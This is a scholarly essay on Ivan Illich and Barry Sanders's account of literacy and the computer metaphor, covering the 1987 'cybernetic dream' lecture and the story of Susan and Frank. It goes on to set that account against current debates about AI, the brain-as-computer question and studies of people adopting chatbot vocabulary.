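Illich explains the computer's relevance in *Computer Literacy and the Cybernetic Dream*, a lecture he gave in Washington in February 1987, published in Spanish as *La alfabetidad informática y el sueño cibernético*. He says that tools act on people in three ways. An engineer uses them to do a job. They can also change how people deal with one another, as the telephone did by creating a new kind of trust between people who cannot see each other. And they can become metaphors that shape thought, as the clock and the written page did. Illich set aside the first two, although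 in *Deschooling Society* he had proposed using a computer as an instrument to match people who wanted to learn or discuss the same thing.

Illich argued that the computer, as a metaphor, changes what people think they are doing when they speak. In the lay literacy lecture he says that words have become "message units", speech has become "the use of language", and conversation has become "oral communication". Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication (1948) measures the information in a message by how improbable it is. A message with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits. If a telegraph office sends four standard messages equally often, each carries two bits, whether it announces a death or orders nails. Shannon said that meaning was irrelevant to the engineer's problem, but Illich feared that people would apply the engineer's description to themselves.

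Illich traced his alarm to a seminar in Chicago, where a young anthropologist said that Illich was not communicating with him. Illich felt that, for the first time in his life, someone had addressed him as a transceiver and not as a person. The anthropologist may only have meant that he was not convinced. The Spanish text dates the seminar to 1946, when Illich was a student in Rome, but it also says that he began to think about the matter twenty years before the lecture. The year was probably 1964, with two digits reversed.

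Illich says people began to abandon literate assumptions in the second quarter of the twentieth century, before they had computers, just as the medieval text took shape before the printing press. He therefore did not blame the computer for the change. The Turing machine then became the metaphor for the new way of thinking. It is an imaginary device that reads one symbol at a time from a paper tape and follows a fixed table of rules, which tells it what to write, which way to move and which rule to apply next. The Spanish version of the Washington lecture dates the device to 1932–33, but Turing published it in 1936. Illich also held that the cybernetic mind, in which people understand themselves as information processors, requires no skill with computers. He thought many people acquired it with as little experience of computers as a thirteenth-century peasant had of pen and parchment.

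Cayley tells a story about Illich offering a student a second glass of cider at his house. She declined because her "sugar requirements" were already met. According to Cayley, she treated the offer as an input to a system with known needs, rather than as hospitality or a question of whether she was thirsty. The story illustrates this attitude well, though her vocabulary came from nutrition science, and nutritionists were telling people about their daily requirements well before people owned computers.

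### Susan and Frank

The main example in the Washington lecture comes from Morris Berman, an American cultural historian. Berman had reviewed several popular writers who promised an alternative to mechanistic science, including Douglas Hofstadter and Rupert Sheldrake. He concluded that they had all built abstract, bodiless systems out of information theory, and he called their shared state of mind the "cybernetic dream".

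Berman's friend Susan taught at a high school in northern Florida, and many of her pupils had computers at home. When she set an essay, they typed in key terms, collected material from data banks, arranged it and handed it in. One week the subject was drought and famine south of the Sahara. A pupil named Frank stayed after class to show her his printout, and she interrupted to ask what he felt about it all. Frank looked at her for a moment and said he did not understand what she meant.

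Illich uses this exchange to describe two types of mind. For Susan, there is a person behind every statement, and words are like the planks of a bridge to that person's feelings. The words "hopeless famine" affect her in a way that the number 33 does not. Frank treats words as units of information, which he assembles into consistent messages with as little noise as possible. His mind passes over the dying camels like a camera, and he wants Susan to grade the pictures.

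Illich only partly sides with Susan, the teacher. She has had to train "her inner Descartes and her inner Pascal" to watch each other, in the English text quoted by the blog post *For Your Consideration*, and without that discipline she could slide into sentimentality. Frank could treat the computer metaphor as a joke, or as an analytical tool that leaves out more than it captures. Illich says he knows many Franks who have become zombies, but also many Susans who react to any mention of computers as fundamentalists react to communism. He advises these Susans to play with the machines for a while, because people who have had fun at the controls are less likely to fall under their spell. He also argued for detachment in *Philosophy… Artifacts… Friendship* (1996), where he asked his audience not to take him for a "technophobe".

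The story is weak evidence. Illich got it second-hand and says he is elaborating on it. A teenager may be baffled when a teacher suddenly asks about his feelings, and a pupil in 1950 who had copied his essay from an encyclopedia might have given the same answer. To show that the computer metaphor made the difference, someone would have to compare pupils who thought in its terms with pupils who did not. The second group would be hard to find if, as Illich claims, the metaphor spreads even among people who don't use computers.

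### How separate are the two minds?

Illich says the mental spaces of the alphabet and the computer are "heteronomous", meaning that they obey different laws, so anyone who accepts the computer as a metaphor goes into exile from the literate mind. He offers little evidence for this, and some of his own material counts against it.

Turing developed his machine by analysing how a clerk does sums with a pencil on squared paper, so the device Illich treats as the emblem of the new mind is modelled on someone writing. A Turing machine also handles signs correctly without understanding them, as Illich thought the Greek alphabet let readers do. Berman saw the cybernetic dream as the fulfilment of three centuries of mechanistic science, which Illich calls a product of the literate mind. This suggests that the computer exaggerates one side of literacy. Illich could answer that a new way of thinking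 may grow out of an old one and still shut people out of it. But if Frank can laugh at the metaphor and Susan can play with the machine, people can still return to literate thinking.

It is also unclear how many people had changed. Illich told CBC that "very many people" had crossed into the new mental space in the mid-1980s, but his evidence was turns of phrase and stories about individuals. A turn of phrase proves little by itself, because people have talked of letting off steam since the nineteenth century without believing they are boilers. Illich would need to show that people who call conversation "communication" listen differently, or expect something different from the person they are talking to.

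The book's first American reviewers nevertheless took this part seriously. Publishers Weekly found the book frustrating and its conclusions "sweeping, ill-defined", but thought the final chapter pinpointed the danger of applying computer terms to dealings between people. Kirkus Reviews considered the book a typical Illich polemic against technological hubris, though tempered by the collaboration with Sanders. The Los Angeles Times thought it deepened the familiar idea of Newspeak but treated language less thoroughly than Jacques Derrida had.

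Foucambert, who thought the ending undecided, objected on political grounds. He saw writing as a tool that ruling classes use to dominate others and that rising classes can seize and put to new uses, and he complained that Illich suggested nothing except withdrawal. The postscript partly answers him. Illich and Sanders say they are not foolish enough to propose a return to the silence before writing, because they are "children of the book", but they still long for the silence of friendship. Foucambert was right that this gives a school or a government nothing to do, though it follows from their diagnosis. If the harm lies in treating another person as a source of messages, no new policy on computers will undo it, and someone has to start treating that person differently. Illich ends the Washington lecture hoping that Susan will go looking for Frank's face.

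## What does the book add to debates about AI and human thought?

In the 1990s Illich and Sanders each wrote another book about reading, taking the argument of *ABC* in different directions. Neither wrote with chatbots in mind, but writers on AI now often refer to Illich's late work in particular.

### From the page to the system

Illich's *In the Vineyard of the Text* (1993) is a commentary on the *Didascalicon*, a guide to reading that the monk Hugh of Saint Victor wrote in 1128, shortly before the look of the page changed. *Bookish*, a summary from Penn State, where Illich was teaching, describes how Hugh's readers murmured the words, sharing them with everyone in earshot. Fifty years later a reader leafed through the pages alone, and Illich writes that this reader would soon "conceive of his own mind in analogy with a manuscript". *ABC* depends on this step from how a page looks to how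 people picture the mind.

Hugh's teaching makes the step harder to date. He trained pupils to arrange the events of the Bible in order in "hiding places" in the heart, and for advanced readers he designed a mental model of Noah's ark so elaborate that drawing it would take 220 square feet of paper. A monk who read in the old way therefore already had something like a storehouse in his head. Illich answers that Hugh's pupils remembered with their bodies, as a moral exercise, and did not consult a map.

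Sanders extended the argument to schooling in *A Is for Ox* (1994). He argued that children need live talk before they learn to read, and that electronic media deprive them of it because a child cannot interrupt a television. According to Publishers Weekly (*Is for Ox, a*, 1994), he believes that only books, not computers, can give the self an "inner space", and that gang members lack the inner restraints that literacy could provide. The reviewer found the indictment overwrought. It also fits poorly with Illich's theory, in which a young man who cannot read still acquires a literate mind from the society around him. A child can interrupt a chatbot, so Sanders would need a different argument against AI. He might argue that a child learns what conversation is for only from someone who can be hurt or pleased by it.

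Illich came to think that the computer was more than a new metaphor. In *Ivan Illich as I Knew Him*, Cayley writes that Illich believed an age of tools, which had begun in the twelfth century, was giving way to an "age of systems" in which people could no longer tell themselves apart from the networks they belonged to. In *La era de los sistemas*, a conversation with Cayley from the 1990s, Illich says that to use a tool, people have to think of themselves as separate from it and know that they can leave it alone. A driver still turns a key to start a car, but when Illich wrote a macro in WordPerfect to sort his footnotes, he felt that he had become both the user and a part of the system.

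The macro is a poor example, because its author can switch the machine off. Illich also concedes that a modern car needs roads, courts, police and emergency wards, so the difference between a car and a computer looks like one of degree. His friend Jean Robert admits in *Introduction to The age of systems in Illich's later thinking* (Conspiratio, 2023) that many of Illich's friends fall into an embarrassed silence when asked about the idea.

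Illich's account of self-description is more interesting. In the 1970s he had criticized people for adopting the values of schools and hospitals, but a pupil who did so still saw himself as a citizen who used the school for his own ends and could demand the same for others. The new type of person sees himself as a subsystem, often as an immune system keeping its balance in a changing environment. Illich thought that talk of rights and political commitment meant nothing to such a person, who could only adjust his inputs and outputs.

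This claim goes further than *ABC*, and AIDS activists in the late 1980s are a good counterexample to it. They taught themselves immunology, talked constantly about their immune systems, and used what they had learned to force American officials to change how they tested and approved drugs. They described their bodies in the language of systems and still made forceful political demands.

### Is the brain literally a computer?

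Illich took it for granted that the computer is a metaphor for the mind, but some scientists say the brain is literally a computer. Blake Richards and Timothy Lillicrap argued in 2022 that computer scientists use the word "computer" for any physical machinery that could in theory compute every computable function. Someone with a pencil and enough paper can follow the rules of any Turing machine, so by this definition the brain is a computer. Outside computer science, people use the word for a manufactured device that turns inputs into outputs one step at a time, and a brain doesn't closely fit that description. Richards and Lillicrap concluded that the disagreement was about words and asked researchers to say which definition they were using.

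Romain Brette, also writing in 2022, did not think definitions would settle the debate. He pointed out that a computer is a machine that somebody programs, so saying that evolution or learning "programs" the brain is a metaphor. He also noticed that engineers took "memory", "calculation" and "information" from the way people talked about minds, and that neuroscientists then took the words back as if they explained minds. Before the 1940s, "computer" itself usually meant a person whose job was to do calculations.

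Illich could accept the technical definition of a computer without giving up any of his argument. The fact that a brain can carry out any computation does not imply that a conversation is an exchange of messages, or that Susan was wrong to ask Frank what he felt. The mistake is to hear "the brain is a computer" in the technical sense and repeat it in the everyday one. The word then still carries scientific authority, but without its technical definition. Illich made the same complaint about "energy".

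Alexis Baria and Keith Cross (2021) come closest to Illich's concern. They asked whom the computational metaphor helps and harms outside the laboratory, and argued that it makes the human mind seem less complex than it is and the computer seem wiser than it is. They wrote about racism and other prejudice in AI systems and worried mainly that people would trust machines too much, while Illich worried about how people who accept the metaphor would treat one another.

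In 2025 the dispute extended to Centaur, a language model that Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and their colleagues had trained further on the records of 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people had made over ten million choices. Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of its training data, and in almost every experiment it did so better than the models psychologists had built for the purpose. Jeffrey Bowers and other critics replied that a model can predict human choices well without working like a human mind. For example, Centaur could recall 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, while people recall about seven.

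In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science* the same year, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues rejected the comparison with minds altogether. They grouped large models with writing, print and internet search, because all of these let people use information that others have gathered. Companies now run the models on long tasks with little supervision, which makes it harder to deny that the models are agents, but the comparison with writing is still a good one.

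Illich and Sanders argue that people came to think of themselves as being like an indexed page, although nobody in the thirteenth century mistook such a page for an intelligent being. If they are right, correcting the public's beliefs about what a language model is will not be enough to stop people from modelling themselves on it. This is the most useful thing *ABC* adds to the debate, but it depends on how strong the book's medieval argument is.

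### Illich's readers on AI

Most writers who use Illich to discuss AI start from his 1970s books. Brake, in *The Anti-conviviality of Generative AI*, asks what Illich would have said about chatbots, and a talk called *The role of the University is to resist AI* is based on *Tools for Conviviality*. Two others draw on his later work.

L. M. Sacasas, in *Your AI Is Not a Tool* (2026), starts from the age of systems. He argues that AI is an environment that changes its users however carefully they use it, so the usual advice to "use it wisely" misses the point. One of his readers, at a company with 600,000 employees, told him that the teams using AI most carefully were losing the ability to tell a good option from a safe one. A computer scientist also told Sacasas that he could feel his own judgment shifting.

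Sacasas says these are anecdotes. They also don't fit his thesis well, because he says that AI changes people while they "naively think" they remain unchanged, and both of his witnesses had noticed the change. As a remedy, he proposes training the senses, a new asceticism he takes from Illich's last writings. Illich had been more relaxed in 1987, when he told worried teachers to go and play with the machines.

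In *On the other shore of today's Nile* (2025), Hine argues that university scholars now turn out papers to satisfy numerical measures of output, and that hardly anyone reads most of them. Once scholarship has become the production of data, Hine argues, it makes sense to replace the scholars with AI. On this account, people acted as components before there was a machine that could replace them, much as Illich thought that people had begun to see themselves as information processors before they had computers. Azaïs has a similar fear in *Artificial Intelligence, or the End of Technics*. He worries less about machines that resemble people than about a society that translates human reasoning into tasks until a person "behaves and acts like a machine".

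Neither Sacasas nor Hine uses *ABC* in these essays, nor does Robert in his account of the age of systems. Cayley mentions the book only in passing. These sources show no sign that *ABC* influenced present arguments about AI, so the link between the two is a comparison.

Sacasas is concerned with people who use AI, whereas the teacher Jac Mullen, quoted in Daily Nous' *AI and the Ecological Accomplishment of Literacy*, is concerned with people who may stop reading. Mullen regards widespread literacy as an achievement that takes great effort and that a society can lose. He means what Illich calls clerical literacy, the ability to read and write. *ABC* suggests also asking whether people who have never opened a chatbot have begun to describe their own thoughts as predictions of the next word.

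The essay *Remembering the Human Microcosm in the Age of Mechanized Intelligence* comes closest to Illich and Sanders's argument. It credits the printing press with creating the private reader "sealed inside its skull", and warns that language models tempt people to think of their minds as machines and their thoughts as statistics. Illich and Sanders would date the private reader earlier.

Language models also make Illich's distinction between the book and the computer less clear. Engineers train them on an enormous quantity of writing, and most people use them by reading and typing, so someone who pictures himself as a language model is picturing something made from text. Language models also resemble the oral singers Parry studied, who composed from a stock of phrases, though a model that drafts and revises before it answers is more like Virgil. None of this fits easily with the exile from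 the literate mind that Illich described.

### Do people talk like chatbots?

There is now fairly good evidence that language models have changed the words people say aloud. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura and colleagues (2024) treated the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as a natural experiment. They identified words that ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve" and "meticulous", and tracked them in recorded speech. In an early version of the study, which covered about 280,000 videos from academic YouTube channels, the use of some of these words rose by as much as half. The team later added podcasts, extended the analysis to more than a million hours of speech, and again found a shift after the release.

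In *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined more than 30,000 papers and 1,000 talks from machine learning conferences and found that words typical of language models, including "significant", had become more common in both the abstracts and the talks. They describe the effect on speech as only beginning to emerge.

A conference speaker may be reading notes that ChatGPT wrote, in which case the talk is a sample of ChatGPT's prose. Bryce Anderson, Riley Galpin and Tom Juzek (2025) avoided this problem by using 22.1 million words of unscripted talk from science and technology podcasts. Words associated with language models became moderately more common after 2022, while their synonyms showed no consistent change. Scripts can't easily explain this result, but it may not hold for everyone, because podcast hosts in these fields probably use chatbots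 more than most people do.

Yakura and colleagues conclude that people internalize the word choices of language models. They may well be right, but this is still far from what Illich feared. "Delve" is an Old English word for digging and implies no theory of the mind. A speaker can pick it up from a chatbot, as he might from a colleague, without changing his beliefs about the mind or the soul.

Better evidence would come from words that compare people with machines, as when someone says that his "context window" is full, meaning that he can't take in any more. Even these can be jokes. In December 2022 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, posted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their colleagues had coined "stochastic parrot" in 2021 for systems that string words together by probability, without reference to meaning. We can't tell from Altman's wording whether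 he meant it literally or was teasing the critics.

Illich was less patient with such distinctions because he thought some words do harm as soon as people speak them. Duden (2003), in *La desencarnación moderna del yo y del tú*, says Illich refused to use loudspeakers even in large lecture halls, and thought words like "communication" and "information" similarly removed bodily presence from conversation. But such words don't necessarily have this effect on everyone who uses them.

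### Picturing oneself as a machine

Psychologists have begun to study how AI affects people's idea of what a human being is, and the results so far are mixed. Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin (2023) had some people read about advances in AI and others read about something unrelated, such as the remarkable abilities of trees. They then asked how essential various attributes are to being human. Those who had read about AI gave more weight to attributes people think machines lack, such as morality and love. The comparison made people stress how they differ from the machine, which is the opposite of what Illich predicted.

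Hye-young Kim and Ann McGill (2025) found something closer to his fear. In their experiments, people who saw machines as having social and emotional abilities then attributed less of a human mind to other people and became more willing to accept poor treatment of employees. The two findings are compatible. People may respond to a machine that calculates by saying that feeling is what counts, but once a machine seems to feel, they can no longer give that answer and are left with a lower standard for everybody.

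Both teams measured reactions to a brief encounter, and neither asked people whether they think of their own minds as working like an AI system. To study Illich's claim, researchers would have to ask this and then find out whether the answer affects how people behave, for instance when a friend apologizes or a pupil hands in an essay about a famine. They would need to follow people over several years and include some who don't use AI, since Illich would expect the change to reach them too.

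Illich and Sanders wrote about how people picture themselves and set no limit on what machines can do, so the successes of AI in 2026 neither refute nor confirm their argument. By contrast, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that programs of the time could not reach certain kinds of skill, and a critic of that sort has to account for every success AI has had since. If Illich was right, people in the 1980s could already think of a friend as a source of messages, when desktop computers could do little more than simple tasks such as sorting footnotes. A machine could also surpass every mathematician alive without leading anyone to think of friends that way.
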